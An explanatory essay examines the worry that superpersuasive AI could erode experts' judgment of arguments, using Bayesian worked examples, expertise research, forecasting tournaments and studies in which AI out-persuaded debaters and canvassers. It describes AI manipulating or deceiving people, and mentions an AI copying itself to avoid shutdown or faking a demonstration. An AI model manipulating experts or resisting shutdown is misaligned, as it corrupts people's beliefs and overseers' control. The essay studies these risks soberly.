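# Superpersuasive AI and Experts' Ability to Judge Arguments

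## The worry about experts and persuasive AI

Superpersuasive AI is artificial intelligence that persuades people better than the most skilled humans can. One worry about it concerns experts, such as doctors, mathematicians and engineers, whose judgment everyone else relies on. Birnbaum (2025) set out this worry in three paragraphs on 11 March 2026, in *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he started in July 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Birnbaum describes himself as a University of Chicago undergraduate interested in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence.

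Birnbaum thinks that when an expert finds an argument convincing today, the argument tends to be correct. Experts can therefore safely be quick to change their minds, and a good deal of intellectual progress comes from their taking strange new ideas seriously. Laypeople are slow to change their beliefs in response to new information, and he thinks they are partly right to be, because the fact that a layperson was convinced of something is weak evidence that it is true. He fears that an AI able to convince experts of anything would put them in the same position. They would change their minds rarely, and often for reasons unconnected with the truth.

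The argument breaks into five premises:

1. An expert's being convinced of a claim is evidence that the claim is true.
2. AI will persuade far better than humans do.
3. AI will convince experts whether or not the claim is true.
4. Experts will then have reason to discount their own sense of being convinced, and they will discount it.
5. This would slow intellectual progress.

Birnbaum hedges throughout and offers no data for any of the premises, though he gives short reasons for premises 1 and 5. He only supposes that AI will become superpersuasive and have power over experts, so a reader who doubts it ever will could still agree with the whole post.

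Premise 3 is a much stronger claim than premise 2. Suppose a chemist's colleagues, arguing as well as they can, convince her of six in ten of the true claims they bring her and one in ten of the false ones. An AI that explained things better might convince her of nine in ten true claims and still only one in ten false ones. It would be a far better persuader than her colleagues, and she would be better off for listening to it. The problem arises when the AI also convinces her of more false claims. If it convinces her of nine in ten of those too, her being convinced is no evidence that a claim is true. If the rate for false claims stays below that, her being convinced is still some evidence, though possibly much weaker than before, so the worry keeps part of its force even if premise 3 is only roughly true.

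Premise 4 combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Experts might have excellent reason to discount their sense of being convinced but never notice, because persuasion this skilled is hard to detect. Or they might come to believe that AI can talk anyone into anything, and stop listening to arguments at a time when AI can do nothing of the kind. In the second case, intellectual progress slows because experts believe premise 3, even though it is false.

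*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, defends a claim close to premise 4 but applies it to everyone who forms beliefs through argument. Michael Dickens, replying to Birnbaum on 15 March, thought the worry irrelevant because AI will have overtaken human experts by the time the problem arises. The broadest treatment is *AI Epistemic Risks*, by Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), which describes three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs. The first is persuasion and manipulation, the second is cognitive offloading, in which people hand their thinking over to AI, and the third is feedback loops, among AI systems and between them and people, that narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Birnbaum's worry is the part of persuasion and manipulation that concerns experts.

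### Persuading, informing and manipulating

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not the message is true. Informing means giving someone facts and leaving the conclusion to them. A radiology department that sends a surgeon a scan is informing her. A colleague who uses the scan to argue for an operation is trying to persuade her. If he hides a second scan that is evidence against operating, or exploits her fear of a lawsuit, he is manipulating her.

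Google DeepMind's researchers take their definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion does not count as persuasion, because a person can at least in theory resist being persuaded.

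*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws the line elsewhere, treating manipulation as overlapping with persuasion but not as a subset of it, and stresses that manipulators often work covertly. A popular test counts influence as manipulation if it bypasses a person's reason, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives counterexamples in both directions. Peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. Accepting what another person tells you often involves no conscious reasoning, yet it would be odd to call ordinary testimony manipulation.

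Even researchers who accept the definitions have trouble applying them, because legitimate and manipulative appeals can occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with measurement in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They had 10,101 people either talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model or read static information cards about public policy, finance and health, and measured how much their beliefs and behaviour changed. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" because manipulative and legitimate appeals may both have contributed to it. The number of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict the size of the change. The participants came from crowd-working platforms,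 so the findings are about laypeople.

The worry about experts doesn't depend much on the exact border between rational persuasion and manipulation, because premise 3 does not require manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, but a false conclusion can withstand it too. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded, for good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An expert can be in the same position when the decisive experiment has not been done yet, or is reported in a literature she does not read. The AI might also have the wrong answer and present all its evidence openly. So a developer could remove all manipulation from a model, and it could still convince experts of false things.

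### Who counts as an expert

An expert is someone whose training and experience make their judgments in a field more accurate than a layperson's. This definition does not depend on titles, and it applies only within a given field, so a cardiologist is a layperson on bridge design.

This definition does not by itself establish Birnbaum's premise 1. An expert may be accurate because of what she already knows, rather than because she can weigh an argument she has never met before. A physician who has seen four thousand cases of pneumonia will recognise the next one, but premise 1 depends on whether she can also spot the flaw in a novel statistical argument about antibiotics.

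Experts are also hard to identify in fields where nobody can check the answers. Birnbaum, who gives philosophy as an example, calls this an open and hard problem. In a December 2025 reply to an earlier post by Birnbaum about deference to experts, Thomas Kwa worried that when nobody has real expertise in a subject, people will treat whoever has the most prestige as the expert. If he is right about some fields, premise 1 may already be false in them, which would leave persuasive AI less to undermine there than in medicine or engineering, where people can see whether patients recover and bridges stand.

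### Calibration and discrimination

Birnbaum writes that experts' judgment is "calibrated enough" that they are more likely to be convinced of a claim if it is true. This phrase conflates two properties, and the argument depends on the difference between them.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 70% confidence are true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones.

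A reviewer who knows that twenty of a hundred claims are true, but not which ones, could give every claim a 20% chance of being true. She would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20% of the claims are true, but her scores wouldn't help an editor tell the true claims from the false ones.

Suppose a specialist scores the same hundred claims. He gives twenty of them a 90% chance of being true, and eighteen of those are true. He gives the other eighty a 2.5% chance, and two of those are true. He is as well calibrated as the reviewer who gave every claim 20%, but his scores are also useful. If he sorted the claims into the same two groups but misjudged his own reliability, giving 99% to the first group and 30% to the second, his calibration would be bad but his discrimination would be unchanged. An editor who knew his record could convert his 99% to 90% and his 30% to 2.5% without losing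 any information.

Anyone with a record of a person's past judgments can therefore correct for poor calibration, but not for a lack of discrimination, because rescaling identical scores can't separate true claims from false ones. Premise 1 depends on discrimination. If experts are convinced of true claims more often than of false ones, the fact that an expert is convinced of a claim is evidence that it is true, even if the expert is overconfident.

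### Two harms: misplaced confidence and refusal to update

Persuasive AI could hurt an expert in two ways that look quite different to an outside observer. Suppose a toxicologist reads arguments for a hundred claims about which compounds damage the liver, and half the claims are true. When humans write the arguments, they convince her of forty of the fifty true claims and five of the fifty false ones. About 89% of the claims that convince her are therefore true, and over the years she has learned to trust her judgment about that much. Then AI systems begin to write the arguments and convince her of forty-five true claims and forty-five false ones, so half of what convinces her is now false.

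If she does not notice, she will be too confident in convincing arguments. She will keep treating them as about 89% reliable when they are now right only about half the time. She will hold forty-five false beliefs instead of five, just as firmly as before. Regulators and doctors who rely on her will adopt her errors, and they will have no warning either, because they trust her based on her record from before the arguments changed.

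If she does notice, she can protect herself by treating a convincing argument as no evidence at all and leaving every claim at 50%. She is then well calibrated, since half the claims are true, and she no longer believes the forty-five false ones. But like the reviewer who gives everything the same score, she no longer separates true claims from false ones in her ratings. She also fails to accept forty true claims that a human's argument would once have convinced her of. She can still learn from her own experiments, but not from arguments, which are how most scientists learn most of what their colleagues have found.

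Unless an expert can tell which arguments an AI wrote or helped to write, she has to discount those of her human colleagues as well. She will then dismiss a young researcher's correct and surprising idea just as she would a machine's false one. This is the harm that troubles Birnbaum most, and the five premises lead up to it. Misplaced confidence requires only the first three premises and an expert who hasn't noticed the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar retreat among the public, in which people give up on finding the truth as it gets harder to tell from falsehood.

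Both harms can occur, in different experts or in the same expert at different times, and reducing one may worsen the other. Telling experts to distrust AI-written arguments should reduce misplaced confidence, but it also makes them more likely to ignore correct arguments. The toxicologist would avoid both harms only if she regained some way to tell true claims from false ones.

Experiments have the same difficulty. If researchers show experts AI-written arguments for false claims and few of the experts change their minds, the experts may have seen through the arguments, or they may have stopped listening to arguments of any kind. To find out which, the researchers also have to show them equally persuasive arguments for true claims and count how many of those claims the experts accept.

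## Why an expert's being convinced counts as evidence

Premise 1 depends on how often arguments for true claims convince an expert and how often arguments for false claims do. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of being convinced. Her being convinced by an argument is evidence for its conclusion if this ratio is well above 1, and no evidence if it is exactly 1. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes being in the latter position when he read fringe ancient history as a layperson. A crank's book convinced him, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He concluded that false arguments in that field sounded as good to him as true ones, so he should ignore how convincing they sounded.

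### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

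The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true before and after considering the evidence. Here the evidence is that an argument convinced the expert, so the likelihood ratio is the rate at which arguments convince her of true claims divided by the rate at which they convince her of false ones.

Suppose an immunologist reads arguments for 1,000 claims, one argument per claim, and 200 of the claims are true. She finds 80% of the arguments for true claims convincing and 20% of the arguments for false ones, so her likelihood ratio is 4. Each claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 0.25. When its argument convinces her, the odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%. Counting the claims gives the same answer. The arguments convince her of 160 of the 200 true claims and 160 of the 800 false ones, so half of the 320 claims she finds convincing are true.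 Of the 680 she finds unconvincing, 40 are true, or about 6%.

In this example, the expert is convinced if the argument strikes her as sound. That reaction is distinct from the probability she should then give the claim, which is only 50% even though she reacts correctly four times out of five. This is because false claims outnumber true ones by four to one, so she is wrongly convinced of a false claim as often as she is rightly convinced of a true one.

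The prior matters even more for the strange new ideas that Birnbaum wants experts to take seriously. If an idea has a 1% chance of being true, one convincing argument raises that chance only to about 4%. Three independent convincing arguments multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the chance to about 39%, high enough that a laboratory might well pay to test the idea.

### Adding a persuader who succeeds either way

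Now suppose an AI writes 30% of the arguments she reads, unlabeled, and convinces her 95% of the time regardless of whether the claim is true. This is the pure form of premise 3. Humans still write 700 of the arguments, 140 for true claims and 560 for false ones, and these convince her of 112 of each. The AI writes the other 300, 60 for true claims and 240 for false ones, and these convince her of 57 true claims and 228 false ones. In total, she is convinced of 169 true claims and 340 false ones.

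She is now convinced of 84.5% of true claims, up slightly from 80%, but her rate for false claims has more than doubled, from 20% to 42.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, so the correct probability for a claim that convinces her is 33%. Three convincing arguments raise the idea that started at 1% to only about 7%, because the effect of the lower ratio compounds with every argument.

The first few AI-written arguments lower the expert's ratio the most. It drops from 4 to about 3 when the AI writes just 10% of what she reads, but only from 2 to about 1.5 when the AI's share rises from 30% to 50%.

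When experts are very good at judging human arguments, their being convinced also loses the most value as evidence. If humans convince a specialist of 80% of true claims and only 1% of false ones, his ratio is 80. If the AI then writes 30% of the arguments and succeeds as often with him as with her, his ratio falls to about 2.9. However well he judges human arguments, his ratio can't exceed 3.5, because the AI alone convinces him of 28.5% of all the false claims. This comparison depends heavily on premise 3, since the skill that protects him from bad human arguments might also protect him from the AI's.

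### Measuring the loss with the Brier score

The likelihood ratio describes what happens when an argument convinces the immunologist, but a full account of the harm should also cover the claims that leave her unconvinced. The Brier score covers both. It is the average, over all the claims, of the squared difference between the probability she states and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

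The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration and discrimination are both calculated by grouping the claims by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that are true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all claims that are true. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, so it is the same for everyone who judges them. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

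| Situation | Probability stated if convinced / if not | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans write every argument | 50% / 6% | 0 | 0.042 | 0.118 |
| AI writes 30%, she does not adjust | 50% / 6% | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.156 |
| AI writes 30%, she adjusts correctly | 33% / 6% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.142 |
| She ignores all arguments | 20% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |

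If she carries on as before after the AI arrives, her score worsens by 0.039. Learning to say 33% where she used to say 50% recovers 0.014 of that and restores her perfect calibration. The remaining 0.024 is lost discrimination, which discounting cannot recover.

If the expert never notices the AI and keeps trusting arguments at the old rate, she does almost as badly as someone who reads nothing. Once the AI writes about a third of the arguments, she does worse than that person. An expert who discounts arguments correctly always scores at least as well as one who ignores them, but whether to ignore them also depends on things the score leaves out, such as the time it takes to read them.

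If the AI's arguments were labeled, she could treat the human arguments as she always did, leave the claims the AI argues for at 20%, and score 0.130. About half of the 0.024 she loses even when she adjusts correctly therefore comes from not knowing who wrote each argument. The rest comes from having no informative argument for 300 claims.

### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the AI argues for 30% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so one in five of the claims it defends is true, just as in the human-written pile. Real persuaders choose what to argue for, and their choices may correlate strongly with whether the claims are true.

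Suppose the human arguments stay the same but half of the AI's 300 claims are true. The AI still convinces her of 95% of its claims, whether they are true or false. Half of all the claims she finds convincing are now true, so she can keep saying 50% and be right. If 90% of the AI's claims are true, the true share rises to 72%, and if only 5% are, it falls to 25%. Being convinced could even be evidence against a claim. This would happen if the AI argued only for false claims and wrote more than four fifths of the arguments for them, because she would then find arguments for false claims convincing more often than arguments for true ones.

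In all these cases, the AI's arguments themselves give the expert no evidence, since they would have convinced her whether or not the claim was true. Her evidence is the AI's decision to defend this claim rather than another. She is relying on the AI as she would on a witness, so she needs to know how reliable it has been. An AI that its developer had trained to defend only conclusions it had checked could be a good witness. An AI that a drug company instructs to defend the safety of whatever the company sells would be a poor one, because the company would have picked the same conclusions whether or not they were true. So even if premise 3 holds in full, experts' beliefs could still become more accurate as long as the AI mostly argues for true claims, though the experts' own judgment would have very little to do with it.

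The example also makes her better informed than a real expert would be. To arrive at 33%, she has to know how much the AI writes and how often it succeeds. If she overestimates either, she will discount too much and learn less from her colleagues than she could. Nobody in the example answers the AI's arguments, whereas in most sciences, when a false claim convinces one specialist, another with a reason to attack it soon comes across it. The example also treats her as either convinced or not, but real conviction comes in degrees. If the AI's arguments left her more certain than any colleague's ever had, her certainty would be a clue that the AI wrote them.

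### Which experts have earned trust in their judgment

How far the ratio exceeds 1 for real experts varies by field. The best-known account of this variation is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had studied professionals such as fire commanders, whose intuition was often very good. They set out to map their disagreements and report that they agreed on most issues.

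They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a pattern stored in the expert's memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This requires an environment regular enough to contain cues that predict outcomes, and enough practice with feedback for the expert to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler add in their handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, that the feedback should be immediate and accurate, and that it can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

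Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers went through particular cases with them, they found that some of the cues the nurses used were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A stock trader doesn't meet the first condition, however long he works. Kahneman and Klein point out that if public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it.

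Political forecasting also fails this test, at least over long periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated and experienced experts, and after fifteen years they had clearly done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the people, because large-scale history is too complicated to predict. By the definition of expertise used here, these people were not experts in long-range forecasting, even if they knew a lot about the politics of the countries they studied. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat their being convinced of a forecast as strong evidence for it, even with no AI involved.

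Weather forecasters can learn from their predictions much more easily. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and within a year she has hundreds of results. Even so, Kahneman and Klein cite research in which forecasters were better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail. They call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals. The psychologist James Shanteau put physicists, mathematicians, livestock judges and test pilots among the occupations in which experience brings real skill, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts among those in which it doesn't. He put physicians, nurses and auditors in both groups. An auditor, for example, may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at spotting signs of fraud.

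A single likelihood ratio for experts, or even for one expert, is therefore a simplification. The immunologist might have a ratio of 20 for arguments about the antibodies she measures every week and a ratio close to 1 for arguments about how a vaccination campaign will change public opinion. A persuader who knew this would lead her from the first subject to the second without her noticing.

She might not notice because confidence is a poor guide to where skill ends. Kahneman and Klein say that no inner signal separates a correct intuition from one produced by a crude mental shortcut. People's confidence often depends much more on how coherent their information is than on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. Kahneman experienced this when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments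 predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. A persuader can exploit this, since skilled advocates know how to make a case coherent.

Inconsistency also lowers discrimination. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tested both the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently. Such inconsistency lowers the immunologist's rate for true claims and raises the rate for false ones.

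All this evidence is about experts judging cases, such as a fire or a patient, and judging an argument may be easier. Very strong chess players see ideas that other grandmasters miss, but the other grandmasters can recognise that an idea is sound once somebody explains it. If science works the same way, an expert can tell that a new idea is right even if they would never have thought of it, which Birnbaum's argument requires.

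But checking helps only those who do it. Shane Frederick asked students the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, and about 90% at somewhat less selective universities, said ten cents. A few seconds of arithmetic shows that the answer is five. Statisticians have made similar mistakes in their own subject. Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample various studies needed. The respondents trusted their intuition and got it wrong, although they certainly knew the rules that would have given the right answer.

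Slow or missing feedback is a bigger obstacle. A fire commander learns within minutes whether the floor held. A scientist who accepts an argument about the cause of a disease may wait ten years to learn whether it was right, and if she rejects it, she may never hear of it again. On Kahneman and Klein's conditions, then, her judgment should be least reliable for the arguments that are hardest to test, including those for many new and strange ideas.

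Persuasive AI would also change the environment in which experts learned their cues. Until recently, an author who discussed the literature fluently and anticipated the obvious objections had usually worked hard on the problem, so reviewers could reasonably be impressed. If an AI can produce the same signs for any conclusion, they no longer indicate sound work, and reviewers will take time to adjust. Kahneman and Klein borrow Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for settings where experience teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. Experts who accept an AI's false argument and publish their agreement could similarly mislead colleagues who count each publication as independent confirmation.

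### Scientists judging their rivals' work

Peer review is closer to Birnbaum's case than firefighting is, because reviewers judge whether arguments in their own field hold up. Clark (2022) discusses what she calls Planck's principle, after the physicist's remark that new theories win when their opponents die. Her slides cite half a dozen studies, the earliest from 1975, in which scientists' prior beliefs and their theoretical and political leanings affected how they evaluated their own and their peers' research.

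Some of that influence is reasonable. A physicist who reads about a machine that produces more energy than it uses should suspect the measurements because of what she already believes. Bayes' rule accounts for such beliefs through the prior. But if her prior also decides whether an argument seems sound to her, then her being convinced is mostly evidence of what she thought beforehand. An editor who knows which school of thought she belongs to learns much more when she recommends a paper whose conclusion she dislikes than when she recommends one from her own school.

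Scientists sometimes change their minds, at least partly, about a rival's theory. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and run a study together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scientists who had taken part in one whether they or their opponents had changed their views. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classified as complicated. Few abandoned their original theory. A typical middle position was that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. One scientist rejected the question on the grounds that a scientist's prior beliefs have no bearing on science.

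These figures are some support for the idea that experts respond to reasons, but they are self-reported and come from people who had volunteered to work with an opponent. The opponents had also run new experiments together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of argument.

### Experts and superforecasters argue about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped set up, has run two exercises that come closer to isolating it. Both brought together experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-range predictions on many subjects, and encouraged them to change each other's minds about threats to humanity.

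The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions so distant that they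 would never face embarrassment for being wrong.

Participants offered more ordinary explanations in the comments on the announcement. One doubted that people could work through such complicated disagreements in written comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users who wrote hasty notes and waited more than a week for feedback. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that two months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions.

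The institute's second exercise, in April and May 2023, dealt with most of these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was probably not due to misunderstanding.

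The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the worried group's fell by a quarter, which narrowed the gap between them from a factor of about 330 to about 210. By comparison, a single convincing argument would have moved the immunologist's odds by a factor of 4. The groups' small shift was not all due to argument, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

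These results count against Birnbaum's picture of experts who update readily, but only in a narrow range of cases. The participants were arguing about an unprecedented event several decades away, a subject on which Kahneman and Klein would expect nobody's judgment to be worth much. The second exercise was small and recruited people because they disagreed strongly. An institute employee, replying to a comment on the tournament, thought that most of the experts had arrived with considered views. If so, they had probably weighed many of the arguments already and had no reason to change their minds again on hearing them. An oncologist reading about a new drug trial is judging a more familiar and immediate question, wasn't chosen for disagreeing with anyone, and hasn't already weighed the new evidence.

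Superforecasters in the tournament would have been more accurate on some AI questions if the domain experts had persuaded them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025, but the experts came closer on AI. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. Experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, so both groups underestimated progress. However, the same improvements in language models lay behind all three results, which are weak evidence about who is right about 2100.

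Premise 1 can also hold for experts who seldom change their minds. Suppose an immunologist is convinced by arguments for only 8% of true claims and 2% of false ones. Her ratio is still 4, so when an argument does convince her, that is as strong a sign that the claim is true as it was for her more open-minded colleague. But she learns far less from reading. Her Brier score is 0.157, hardly better than the 0.160 she would get by ignoring arguments altogether. If many experts are like her, one of them being convinced is still useful evidence, and they have less to lose from persuasive AI because they weren't learning much from arguments anyway.

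One finding from the second exercise suggests that experts do rely on premise 1, though they mostly apply it to their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked which future developments would most change participants' estimates. For both groups, one of the most informative was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign that important new information had appeared. An AI might therefore change a whole community's views by convincing a few respected members, even if most other members never read its arguments.

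The sceptics were much less willing to be moved by arguments. They gave little weight to theoretical cases with several steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On this subject, they already treated convincing arguments much as Birnbaum fears all experts eventually will. An AI would probably have had little effect on them through argument alone, but might have had a large effect if it could fake a demonstration.

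## What superpersuasive means, and how close AI is

Premise 2 is that AI will be far more persuasive than humans, and people who disagree about it are often comparing AI with different humans. AI could be more persuasive than an average person, which is a low standard, since most people have never practised changing a stranger's mind. It could be superpersuasive, meaning more persuasive than the best human persuaders, such as champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Or it could be near-irresistible, meaning it could convince nearly anyone of nearly anything, which no human can do.

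A superpersuasive AI might still fail most of the time. If the best human advocate changes one mind in twenty on abortion, an AI that changes two in twenty is twice as persuasive but still fails with eighteen.

### Which sense the worry needs

Birnbaum fears a near-irresistible AI that can convince experts of anything, but his argument also holds for a much weaker persuader. When an AI wrote 30% of the arguments that the immunologist read and convinced her 95% of the time regardless of the truth, her likelihood ratio fell from 4 to about 2. If the AI convinces her only 30% of the time, again regardless of the truth, she is convinced of 130 of the 200 true claims and 184 of the 800 false ones, so her ratio is about 2.8. On the scale of odds, this weaker persuader does about half as much damage as the near-irresistible one.

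An AI no more persuasive than a hired lobbyist could do harm by writing a large share of what experts read. Experts have always had to deal with lobbyists and salesmen who will argue for whatever their employer wants, but those people are expensive and there are only so many of them.

So the worry applies even without superpersuasion, if an AI fairly often convinces experts of claims in their own fields whether or not the claims are true. Superpersuasion would increase the harm. Researchers have measured superpersuasion better than other parts of the problem, though almost entirely on laypeople.

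### The record up to 2025

IBM's Project Debater, an early system that Slonim and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, could take part in a live debate but could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. In a 2023 meta-analysis of experiments comparing AI with human communicators, Huang and Wang found the two about equally persuasive overall.

AI was more persuasive than laypeople in studies that came out in 2025. Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and found it more persuasive than human opponents when it had some personal information about the person it was debating. Schoenegger and colleagues found that a language model was better at steering people towards particular answers in a quiz than humans who could earn a bonus for succeeding.

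Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on what makes language models persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 members of the public. Training a model to persuade, after its general training, increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Making models larger or having them tailor their messages to each person mattered less. Developers could therefore make models more persuasive without first making them more intelligent.

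### AI against debaters and canvassers

These contests left open whether AI could beat people who are unusually good at persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The "expert humans" are experts at persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were members of the public recruited and paid through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

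In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten stances on UK policy. They then took turns exchanging text messages with a human or an AI, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. People's ratings can change just because they answer the same question twice, so the researchers measured every persuader's effect against the change in this group.

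The AI persuaders were six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to focus on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

The human persuaders ranged from 132 ordinary people recruited on Prolific to world champion debaters. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament over three weeks and invited roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people who competed, who held 9,475 conversations in total. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy stances by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

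The pay was high for a study of this kind. Tournament winners and debaters earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater as effective as the AI would have earned £15 per conversation. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
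| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
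| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | As above, plus 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI beat every group. The debaters were 3.6 points ahead of laypeople, thanks to years of competition and a good deal of preparation, and AI was another 4.6 points ahead of the debaters. The canvassers did slightly worse than the amateurs who had won the tournament, perhaps because canvassers normally work face to face.

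Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9. The statistical method pulls extreme results towards the group average, because they can be partly due to luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (two for each coached debater, one for everyone else) were significantly above the AI's, but luck alone would have produced about 16.

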